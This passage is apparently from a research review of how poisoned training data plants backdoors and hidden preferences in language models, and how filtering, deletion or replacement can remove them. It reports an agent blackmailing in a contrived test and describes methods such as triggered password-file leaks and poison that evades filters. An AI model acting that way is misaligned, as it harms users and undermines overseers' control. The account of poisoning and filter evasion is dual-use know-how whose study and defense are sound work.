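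The documents for the gibberish backdoor were longer, which explains part of the contrast but not all of it. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents containing 420,000 tokens, and these reliably produced gibberish. The 2,500 documents contained slightly more text, about 500,000 tokens, but left only a trace of the more complex behavior. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish during pretraining and Hu and colleagues measured the commands after three further stages of training.

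It is also unclear whether a backdoor that survives post-training takes a fixed number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8%, less than it had with 2,500. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in a smaller training set of 40 billion tokens. If only the number of documents mattered, the larger model should have done about as well. The poisoned share was two and a half times as high in the smaller model's data, which may have helped. But these were single runs, and Hu and colleagues attribute the odd order of the two low doses to chance. Their results neither confirm nor rule out a fixed number for persistent backdoors, but they show that any such number for this behavior is far above 250.

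### Why studies disagree about persistence

The best-known evidence that backdoors last comes from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave after a trigger, for example by writing code with security flaws. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, which were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked better than the other methods, especially in smaller models.

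Zhang and colleagues objected that this kind of poisoning happens after pretraining and requires a large amount of malicious data, which a real attacker may be unable to supply. In their own experiments, which poisoned only the pretraining data, some behaviors survived SFT and preference training and others did not. Some models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Backdoors that made a model repeat its private instructions also survived, as did a bias toward certain products and false facts, neither of which needed a trigger. A backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not survive, and poisoned models given the trigger were no less safe than clean ones.

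Part of the reason may be that the safety examples in post-training came from the same public dataset as the harmful requests in the poisoned documents. The model therefore trained on safe answers to the kind of request the backdoor targeted, while nothing in post-training dealt specifically with gibberish or repeating a prompt. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the backdoor properly. The models often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer when the trigger was present.

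*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments with more capable models, Llama-3 8B and several Qwen3 models. The backdoor again made the model answer harmful requests, and poisoning 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or 90 samples, was enough for a success rate above 90%. This time the backdoor clearly worked before the later training began, and clean preference training on harmlessness data still deactivated it. Afterward, the model responded to harmful requests in much the same way with and without the trigger. This supports the view that safety data removes such backdoors because it covers the same requests.

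Training on ordinary task data can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming agents that leak a file of passwords when they read a certain comment in the code. After training on about 2,300 pairs of examples, with and without the trigger, the backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of agents solving programming problems reduced the success rate to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on further programming tasks then barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

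A backdoor that works 7% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 32 succeeds would be 1 − 0.93³², or about 90%.

Zhan and colleagues explain the decline during SFT with a simple approximation. The "backdoor loss" measures how improbable the model finds the malicious response when the trigger is present, so a strong backdoor has a low loss. One step of clean training changes it as follows:

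new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (g_b · g_c)

Here η is the learning rate, and the gradients g_b and g_c describe how the backdoor loss and the loss on the clean data would change if each weight increased slightly. Their dot product is positive if a small step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, in which case clean training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, clean training erodes the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the model can keep improving at its new task while the backdoor stays as it was.

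Survival therefore depends on the backdoor's initial strength and on how much the clean data works against it. In all three models, the product was negative before SFT began, which fits the decline. The 7-billion-parameter model started with the strongest backdoor, which the clean data worked against least, and it kept the most of its backdoor after SFT. Zhan and colleagues also compared versions of a model in which the clean data initially had almost no effect on the backdoor. After SFT, the weakest of these backdoors still worked on 23% of prompts and the strongest on up to 95%. The formula can't predict the whole course of training because it describes a single small step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps.

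The product is strongly negative for counter-examples and often near zero for a random sample of clean text. That would explain why 200 examples containing the trigger removed a backdoor that 20,000 clean samples didn't affect.

The formula does not cover reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues do not explain its effect. Reinforcement learning probably removes so little of the backdoor because it can only penalize what the model does in training. If the trigger never appears there, the agent never leaks the file and receives no penalty for it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning even strengthened a nearly dormant backdoor when the implanted behavior happened to earn a higher reward.

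The content of the later training data explains more of the disagreement between studies than model size or the stage of poisoning does. Safety training that consists mostly of conversations, for instance, contains little that would change how a model writes code after a trigger. Larger models retained their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, but Zhan and colleagues found no such trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters. Backdoors from both pretraining and fine-tuning survived in some studies and disappeared in others.

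The stated rules are the hardest case for this explanation, because the clean data for those agents was full of terminal commands, yet the backdoor survived. If Hu and colleagues are right, it survived because the data covered the right task but never contradicted the rule. They did not try examples that contradict it, such as requests that contain the trigger and receive a safe command. A few hundred such examples might remove the backdoor, as they did for simpler backdoors, but a rule taught by half a million documents might take many more.

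## Removing an implanted behavior by deleting or replacing documents

A developer can find the poisoned documents, delete them or replace them with clean ones, and repeat the original training instead of training the poisoned model further. This removed the behavior completely in the financial-advice experiment because the researchers knew every document to delete. A search of a web-sized collection will usually find only some of the poisoned documents, and the result then depends on those that remain.

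### How much of the poison a filter has to catch

For the gibberish backdoor, 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. Suppose an attacker inserts 2,500 and a filter catches 80% of them. That leaves 500, twice the number known to work. Getting down to 100 takes a filter that catches 96%. If the attacker inserts N documents, the filter's recall (the share of poisoned documents it catches) has to be at least

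recall = 1 − 100/N

| Poisoned documents inserted | Left after a filter with 80% recall | Recall that leaves only 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 60% |
| 500 | 100 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 5,000 | 99.6% |

Removal works only if the developer misses no more than about 100 documents, however many were inserted, so an attacker who knows the filter can defeat it by inserting more.

The calculation treats all poisoned documents as equally potent. Real filters tend to catch the most blatant ones first, and if the rest are weaker, lower recall might be enough. When the poison is as uniform as the gibberish documents, a filter may catch either nearly all of it or almost none, since a rule that recognizes one document will recognize nearly all the others. False positives matter less at this stage. The largest model in the 250-document study trained on as much text as about 155 million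 documents of the poisoned documents' length, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean text would discard only about 1.5 million of them.

Some filters for fine-tuning data do reach the necessary recall. *GradSentry* (2026) describes one that looks for unusual patterns in the gradient each example produces. On four datasets in which 10% of the examples taught a model to add a web address to its answers, the filter caught every poisoned example. It also caught them all when an attacker who knew the method padded the prompts with other meaningful text, because the malicious ending of the response still produced an unusual gradient. However, the filter sets its threshold by finding a gap between two groups of scores. That gap is easy to see when 10% of the examples are poisoned, but it may not be visible when the poison is as rare as in the largest pretraining run, where the 250 documents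 made up about one token in 600,000.

### Retraining without part of the poison

Experiments on image classifiers had already shown that partial deletion can achieve little. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of some training pictures and gave those pictures a wrong label. The classifier learned to give that label to any picture with the white patch. To simulate a developer who had found only some of the bad pictures, the researchers removed a random 10%, 20% or more of them and retrained the classifier from scratch. When 1% of the training data had been manipulated, deleting 80% of the bad pictures did not remove the effect.

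The poisoned pictures that remained after deletion were probably enough for the attack to work on their own. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets Goel and colleagues used, has 50,000 training pictures. Poisoning 1% of them gives 500 poisoned pictures, and deleting 80% of those leaves 100, or 0.2% of the data. Goel and colleagues report similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data from the start.

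Most unlearning algorithms in their comparison did no better than retraining, because they were designed to imitate it with less computation. The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the flagged pictures than for the rest of the data. It removed the white-patch backdoor when only 10% of the bad pictures had been identified, which on CIFAR-10 would be about 50 of the 500 that installed it. However, it also made the classifier noticeably less accurate on ordinary pictures.

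The same method failed completely on a second kind of corruption, in which the researchers swapped labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. This is possibly because the response to a white patch depends on a few weights that do little else, while confusing cats with dogs involves the same weights the model uses to distinguish them. If so, the method's success depended on the behavior being narrow and separate from the model's useful abilities.

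Goel and colleagues gave the developer a random sample of the bad pictures, as if someone had carefully checked a random part of the data. Real filters rarely provide such a sample. They also considered using the known examples to search for the others. This should work when the manipulation is easy to spot and there are many examples, but results in learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when the manipulation is subtle and there are few.

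### Tracing the poison from one bad output

A developer may notice a model's bad output long before finding any bad training data. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single image that a poisoned classifier gets wrong and traces the error back to the training images that caused it.

Their method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. The core of the calculation is a dot product of two gradients, much like the one that Zhan and colleagues used to explain when clean training erodes a backdoor, with a correction for how the loss curves around the finished model. Used directly, these scores missed most of the poisoned pictures and flagged many clean ones. Li and colleagues therefore look at how the scores change when they disturb the affected picture. The procedure has four steps:

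1. Calculate the influence of every training picture on the misclassified picture.
2. Give the misclassified picture a random label, blur it, rotate it or shift its colors, and calculate the scores again. Repeat this with many different changes.
3. Flag a training picture if its score falls sharply under nearly all of the changes.
4. Retrain without the flagged pictures, or use an unlearning algorithm on them.

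Relabeling breaks the link between the attack and its result, so the influence scores of the poisoned pictures drop sharply each time. A clean picture's score may fall with one change, but rarely with every change. In one CIFAR-100 test with 125 poisoned pictures and 49,875 clean ones, the scores of all 125 poisoned pictures fell consistently.

Across three kinds of attack, removing the pictures found this way worked better than removing those found by five other detection methods. One of the attacks, Witches' Brew, alters pictures imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. Retraining without the flagged pictures worked well despite false alarms. Selective Synaptic Dampening and an algorithm that reverses training on the flagged pictures, which both edit the finished model, lost a lot of accuracy when many of those pictures were clean.

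Li and colleagues show that one bad output can be used to find enough of the poisoned training examples that removing them eliminates the backdoor. Applying this to large language models is harder because it requires scoring every training example, which is feasible for 50,000 pictures but a much larger task for billions of documents. Someone must also have seen the backdoor operate, and its trigger is meant to prevent that in ordinary testing.

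### Poison without visible content

All of these methods assume that each poisoned document differs detectably from clean ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poison for which that assumption mostly fails. They told a teacher model to love an entity (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to answer 52,000 everyday prompts concisely. They then discarded every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns related to the entity or in which another language model detected any positive sentiment toward it. The remaining answers look like ordinary short answers, such as "A software intermediary" as an explanation of an API.

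Students fine-tuned on these answers still acquired the teacher's preference. When asked to name a favorite, such as a political leader or religion, they often named the implanted entity. Students trained on answers the same teacher gave without the instruction almost never did. The attack also worked between unrelated models, as text from Google's Gemma 3 shifted the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Subliminal learning is a similar effect, but it usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model.

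Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defenses that act on the data. On a standard backdoor dataset with the visible trigger "BadMagick", a check for unusual word frequencies and a language model judge each caught 100% of the poisoned samples. But on the Phantom Transfer data, the same two filters caught less than 6%, even when given the target and exact details of how the attack worked. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the entity as its favorite after two of the strongest defenses. The comparison column comes from datasets with a random 10% of samples removed.

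| Entity | Random 10% removed | Informed judge removes suspects | Another model paraphrases every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing cut the rate by half or more for three of the four entities. Each figure rests on 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, paraphrasing the whole dataset left much of the preference in place.

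A few of the samples that the judge flagged suggest how the data might pass on the preference. A list of forgotten party supplies in the pro-British data included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags", and a condolence message opened with "Oh, love". Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn many such associations between wording and subject in pretraining, most of them too faint for a filter to detect in any one document. Consistent with this, answers to open-ended prompts passed on the preference much more effectively than answers to prompts with only a few correct responses. But nobody has identified the features responsible.

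### Why the percentage matters here

The strength of Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage of samples that were poisoned, not on their number. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. A plausible reason, given in a comment on the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, is that the implanted preference has no trigger, so every clean answer to an ordinary prompt trains the model against it. Clean answers don't weaken a backdoor in this way because they never follow its trigger.

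If the percentage of poisoned samples determines the outcome, replacing documents should work better than deleting them. The mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples is 40% poisoned. Deleting half the poisoned samples lowers that to 25% (1,000 of 4,000), while replacing that half with clean samples lowers it to 20% (1,000 of 5,000). The difference is largest when the whole dataset is poisoned, as in the main experiments by Draganov and colleagues. A filter could delete 90% of those samples and the rest would still be 100% poisoned, so their filters would have had a poor chance of success even with much higher recall.

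A developer could also dilute such poison without finding any of it. Adding 5,000 clean samples to the same mixture would lower the poisoned share to 20%. The developer would need far more documents than the attacker wrote, but they could be ordinary ones.

### Replacing one document in a hundred

The strongest evidence that changing a small set of documents can remove an implanted trait comes from *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 26, 2026). The study used the Phantom Transfer datasets because each poisoned answer has a clean counterpart, which the same teacher gave to the same prompt without the hidden instruction. Replacing a poisoned answer with its counterpart therefore changes very little except the poison.

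According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, the experiments used 4,000 poisoned answers and Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. After training on the poisoned data, the student named the implanted entity 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced 1% of the poisoned documents, about 40 if the percentage refers to the full 4,000, and trained again. They compared several ways of choosing which documents to replace:

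| How the documents were chosen | Mention rate after replacing 1% | Mention rate after putting 50% poison into clean data |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic, the study's new method | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% | 9% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| At random | 61% | 0% |

Replacing a random 1% of documents did almost nothing, so the drop to 31% came almost entirely from the choice of documents rather than from dilution. Methods such as MAGIC, which estimate how each document affects the behavior through training, were far better at selecting documents than a judge that only reads the text.

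The last column comes from the reverse experiment, in which the researchers started with clean data and swapped in poisoned documents. The 1% swap in the removal experiment only halved the trait, while the 50% swap here installed it at full strength, so the two percentages can't be compared as the share of documents needed to remove or install it. Barlark also gives no results for smaller installing swaps, so a well-chosen 5% or 10% might have been enough.

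The number of documents that must be replaced to remove the trait depends on which ones are chosen. The two experiments can be compared because a clean dataset with half its documents swapped for poison has the same makeup as a poisoned dataset with half its documents swapped for clean ones. The random half-and-half mixture produced a mention rate of 0%, so replacing a random half of the poisoned dataset should remove the trait entirely, provided the training procedure is the same. But the half-and-half mixture chosen by SwapMagic produced a rate of 66%, slightly above that of the fully poisoned data. A developer would therefore make no progress by replacing the wrong 2,000 documents, but would get halfway to removing the trait by replacing the right 40.

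Barlark's summary also reports that replacing documents generally worked better than deleting them, as expected from the argument about percentages. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found the same difference for traits that nobody had implanted. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

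### How far the result carries

Rosser and colleagues chose this test case partly because it is manageable, and Barlark quotes them as calling it "unrealistically favourable". In this case, it is unusually easy to estimate how small changes to the data affect the training run. Even so, their methods were slow and expensive, which may rule them out for the largest models. Preliminary tests in more realistic settings had negative results.

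Another limitation is that a real developer would have to produce the clean twins, for instance by having a trusted model answer the same prompts again. A developer who can do that for the whole dataset does not need to find the most influential 1%, because replacing everything removes all the poison. Selecting documents is useful only when clean replacements are expensive, as they would be if people had to write them.

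The developer must also know which trait to remove, which looks more feasible. GradDiff, another method in the study, compares the gradients of the poisoned and clean data and doesn't require knowing the target. The themes it produced for the four entities were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, which are close enough to guess all four. Asking the finished model simple questions can also work. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models questions such as what their favorite thing was, a judge found something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. Such questions worked much less well when the researchers hid the preference behind a trigger.

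Leaving out documents selected by their estimated influence can also install behaviors. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists of random numbers. They estimated which numbers would push a model away from naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favorite, and excluded those numbers from the training signal. This changed the models' favorite animal. The results are preliminary, but they mean that a filter's deletions can shift a model in ways unrelated to the poison. The most effective numbers also varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in their random starting point or the order of the data. If the same is true of documents, a set of 40 chosen for one training run may have much less effect in another.

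Partial replacement is especially risky when the behavior has a trigger. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained student models on 30,000 lists, varying the share that came from this teacher and filling the rest with clean lists for other users. The student answered Michael in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists came from the German teacher, but never when all of them did. By the same reasoning as before, a developer who replaced 70% of the fully poisoned set with clean lists for other users would turn harmless data into a working backdoor.

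According to Clarke and colleagues, this happens because the model can attribute the German to either the task or the name. If every example contains both, the model tends to link German to the task of continuing lists, so the German doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. When training also includes clean lists for other users, the model learns that the task alone doesn't predict German and links it to the name instead. A clean twin, as defined in the GhostBusters study, would probably avoid this because it keeps the original prompt, including the name Michael, and changes only the answer. The model would then learn that the name doesn't predict German either, much as counter-examples removed backdoors in further training.

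## Filtering fine-tuning data to remove ordinary traits

Nobody deliberately added most of the traits that make an assistant recognizable, so a developer who wants to remove one has no set of poisoned documents to find. Rosser and Lee tested filtering on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They removed up to a quarter of the fine-tuning data, but this usually reduced the traits no more than removing documents at random.

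### Seven traits of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee started from a copy of the model that had completed pretraining and "mid-training", a further 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To keep repeated runs affordable, they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official fine-tuning data. They then chose seven traits that differed between the models before and after fine-tuning:

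- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every document for each trait in four ways. A language model judged how strongly the document might encourage the trait. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, compared the document with strong examples of the trait and of its opposite. A third method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity on the document in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the trait. The fourth method used EK-FAC, a way of calculating influence functions for large models.

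For each trait and method, they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of documents (about 2,500), retrained from the same starting model, and compared the result with a model that had lost a random 10%. They repeated this with 25%. Deleting the highest-scoring documents clearly reduced refusal. For the other six traits, deleting 10% worked no better than random deletion, and deleting 25% still left much of the trait in place. One probe seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the model scored like the starting model on all the other traits too.

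The most surprising failure was in filtering out the model's habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents, or some 50, contained "valid" together with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting 2,500 documents selected for this trait did not make the habit any less frequent.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar mismatch between the documents that appear to teach a fact and those that most affect a model's accuracy on it. Deleting every document labeled as evidence for 50 facts and retraining lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by only 9 percentage points. Deleting the documents selected by gradient-based methods lowered it further. Some of those documents taught the general pattern of an answer rather than the fact itself.

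The selection methods do work when there is a distinct batch to find. Rosser and Lee also tried them on their half-and-half mixture of risky financial advice and harmless chats. Each method deleted 6,000 of the 12,000 documents:

| Selection method | Finance samples left after deletion | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
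| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 163 | 0% |

EK-FAC left fewer finance samples than the activity-shift method did, but about twice as much misalignment, so misalignment depended on which samples remained as well as how many. The judge missed 163 finance samples, too few to cause measurable misalignment in this mixture.

### What fine-tuning on code alone produced

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven traits came from an assistant character that the model had already learned, and that fine-tuning only brought it out. Mid-training had included Tulu 3, an earlier collection of assistant data that Ai2 reused for the official fine-tuning set. To test the idea, they fine-tuned the starting copy only on coding problems, which have little to do with politics or feelings. They also checked whether the starting copy would show the traits without fine-tuning, by having it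 begin its reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening that helps it stay on task.

| Trait | After fine-tuning on code alone | Starting copy with "Okay, " |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly answers | Appeared | Closer to the fine-tuned model |
| Bold type | Appeared, but weaker | A clear gap remained |
| Validating feelings | Appeared, but weaker | A clear gap remained |
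| Refusal | Did not increase | Did not increase |

If almost any assistant-like document brings out the whole character, no small group of documents is responsible for the trait. In one test, Rosser and Lee used the judge to find documents that encouraged presenting both sides, and deleted more and more of them. The trait declined just as fast when they deleted documents at random.

Refusal was different because it seems to depend on documents in which the assistant refuses something, which are rare among coding problems. When Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the documents most associated with refusal, the trait came back.

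This explanation does not cover the validation of feelings. Rosser and Lee took answers from Ai2's published model, cut them off just before a trait appeared and had the starting copy continue them. It continued much as the published model did for most traits, but not for refusal or validation. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught both, yet filtering worked only for refusal. The judge may have failed on validation partly because its instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. But the other three methods had no such instructions and also failed.

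### Tracing a loss of refusals

In a larger experiment, the interpretability company Goodfire was also able to trace documents about refusal, but had to delete many of them. It studied an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused harmful requests even when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit, but afterward it often complied.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to rank all 378,000 pairs of better and worse answers by how much they resembled this change. In the highest-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful or explicit request and the other refused. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the labels on the same pairs instead, so that the refusal counted as better, reduced them by 78%. Ai2 reports that Goodfire also traced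 part of a later Olmo model's loss of refusals to such pairs.

Deleting the 30,000 pairs removed 8% of the data but left more than a third of the harmful behavior. So even when a trait has recognizable sources, removing it can require deleting far more documents than it takes to install a simple backdoor.

### Objections to the OLMo study

In Rosser and Lee's own test, only 49% of their fine-tuned model's responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the version Ai2 published. Filtering may affect a model that has only partly learned to be an assistant differently than it would a fully trained one. Scores for the traits also often fell together with scores for acting as an assistant.

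A reader of the post commented that mid-training now contains much of the same kind of data as fine-tuning. If so, deleting documents only from the fine-tuning set leaves many similar documents in place. Rosser and Lee had partly checked this by repeating the deletions on a copy of the model that had not gone through mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings at 10%, but they still found the effect surprisingly weak. Another reader called the title misleading, and one of the researchers agreed that the results don't apply to filtering pretraining data.

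The most specific objection concerns bold type. When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from documents instead of deleting the documents, the share of answers with bold type did not fall. A reader who attempted a quick replication found that stripping the markers from the right documents did reduce bold type, and said that the original test had changed only the coding data. The reader also could not reproduce the reported rise in bold type from 29% to 96%, because with a standard chat format the starting copy already used it in 69% of answers. The replication used different questions, and the reader warned that it might contain subtle errors, but it still leaves the bold-type result less certain than the others. The 69% figure would also support Rosser and Lee's view that fine-tuning brings out traits the model already has.

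One commenter proposed that the remaining signal comes from features that suggest a certain character and are spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret, as may also happen in Phantom Transfer. One of the researchers found this reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but suspected that the signal in Phantom Transfer is subtle but meaningful, so that an expert on Catholicism might notice a slight bias in every document. In either case, a filter that deletes the worst 10% of the data would leave most of the signal.

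### Where Gemini's traits come from

Google DeepMind ran into the same problem in its own commercial models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and SFT. The tests covered unsafe answers, excessive refusals, decisions in ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks and behavior on 50,000 real user prompts. Both kinds of model scored very similarly, so reinforcement learning and other later stages seem to have changed these properties little.

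One reader noted that the comparison does not separate the effects of SFT and pretraining. Another suggested the result might simply mean that Gemini's later safety training was weak. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other companies' models and warns that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

If SFT matters this much, filtering its data is an obvious way to remove a bad trait. Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated why this often fails, using three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

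- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion: the model doubts that it is really 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year.
- Blackmail: in a contrived test, the model acts as an agent with access to compromising information and uses it as leverage.

One experiment compared two copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned on different answers to the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. One copy was fine-tuned on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other on the original answers, which came from the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Date confusion and blackmail persisted only in the copy fine-tuned on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave results similar to the original answers. Since the prompts were the same each time, the difference must have come from the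 answers.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the OLMo prompts replaced Gemini's own, regardless of which teacher wrote the answers. Google DeepMind could not tell whether Gemini's prompts left the right behavior unclear or contained frustrating tasks that led to distressed answers.

### Switching the teacher and dropping the prompts

The researchers next looked for the part of the 10,000 prompts responsible for each trait. In one series, they used Gemini's answers for a selected group of prompts and the OLMo answers for the rest. They did the reverse in another. They also tried dropping the selected prompts.

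The prompts that mattered for date confusion were the 734 for which either Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's to the rest produced the trait, even though OLMo's answers made up more than 90% of the data. Using OLMo's answers to these prompts and Gemini's to the rest removed the trait. But dropping these prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest hardly changed it.

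Google DeepMind describes these groups as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. "Necessary" is a little misleading, since the traits persisted without them. When the role-play prompts were dropped, the model had no guidance on role-play and apparently generalized from Gemini's other answers. Switching the teacher instead gave the model 540 examples of an assistant that handles role-play differently.

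In this experiment, the same 540 documents could install blackmail or remove it, depending on who wrote the answers. Fewer documents might have been enough for either, so 540 is an upper bound. The experiment does not show how many documents would have to be deleted to remove the behavior, because the researchers tested only a few groups, and deleting a different 540 might have worked better.

Blackmail also seemed easier to install than date confusion. When the researchers mixed answers from the two sources at random, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share, while blackmail needed fewer Gemini answers. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate. These prompts all came from a safety dataset, and at least one source had refused each of them. The blackmail results were noisier, however, and the researchers call all the findings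 preliminary.

Gemini 3 Flash fine-tuned on OLMo answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other versions, and when it did notice, it was the least likely of them to act on it. This suggests that the OLMo answers did not merely make the model too weak to notice the opportunity, although OLMo itself almost never noticed it.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast between deleting and rewriting examples in four open models. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. They mainly targeted abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting the answers could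 reliably increase or decrease the behavior.

They repeated the experiment with refusals in OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the unmodified model had a safety score of 84.1%. Deleting the 2.5% of examples that supposedly contributed most to refusal lowered the score to 82.5%, while rewriting their answers to comply lowered it to 41.6%. Rewriting a random 2.5% lowered it to 63.1%, so the selection helped, but much of the effect came from the new answers. On another test of harmful requests, rewriting random examples reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the selected ones.

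Luo and colleagues deleted a much smaller share of the data than Rosser and Lee, who reduced refusals by deleting 10%. This may explain why the deletions by Luo and colleagues did so little. Their results suggest that a method can find the right documents even when deleting them has a weak effect, because changing the answers in those same documents can have a strong one.

### Seven possible explanations

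Engels and Nanda began with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. The table gives each one and what the experiments imply for date confusion and blackmail:

| Hypothesis | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalization | The filter misses mild examples, which teach the stronger form of the trait | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Answers transmit the teacher's traits even when their content is unrelated | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
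| Persona from pretraining | The model learned about a "Gemini" character in pretraining, and SFT tells it to be that character | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from post-training | The model infers from all the SFT data what kind of assistant would write it, and that assistant has the trait | Still possible |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts don't settle how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the cause, because changing only the answers removed the trait |
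| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait, even with good answers | Not the cause, for the same reason |
| Trait fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce the trait | Ruled out by the OLMo answers |

The gradual rise of date confusion in the random mixtures is weak evidence that the model infers a persona, since each Gemini answer would make that persona a little more likely. But mild examples of the trait, the other remaining explanation, could add up in the same way. If they are the cause, a sensitive enough filter could in principle catch them all, whereas if the model infers a persona from all of the teacher's answers, the filter would have to delete most of them.

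The prompts could still be a cause of the negative emotion. Pretraining may also contribute, because OLMo fine-tuned on its own data showed much less negative emotion than Gemini fine-tuned on the same data.

### Subliminal learning

Filters would have the most trouble with subliminal learning, the hypothesis that a model's answers can transmit a trait even when they look perfectly clean. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not strictly a list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same original model on the rest. In the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the copy named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher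 without the instruction had no such effect.

The effect also appeared with other animals and trees, and when the data was computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Neither the researchers nor language models could reliably detect the traits in the data.

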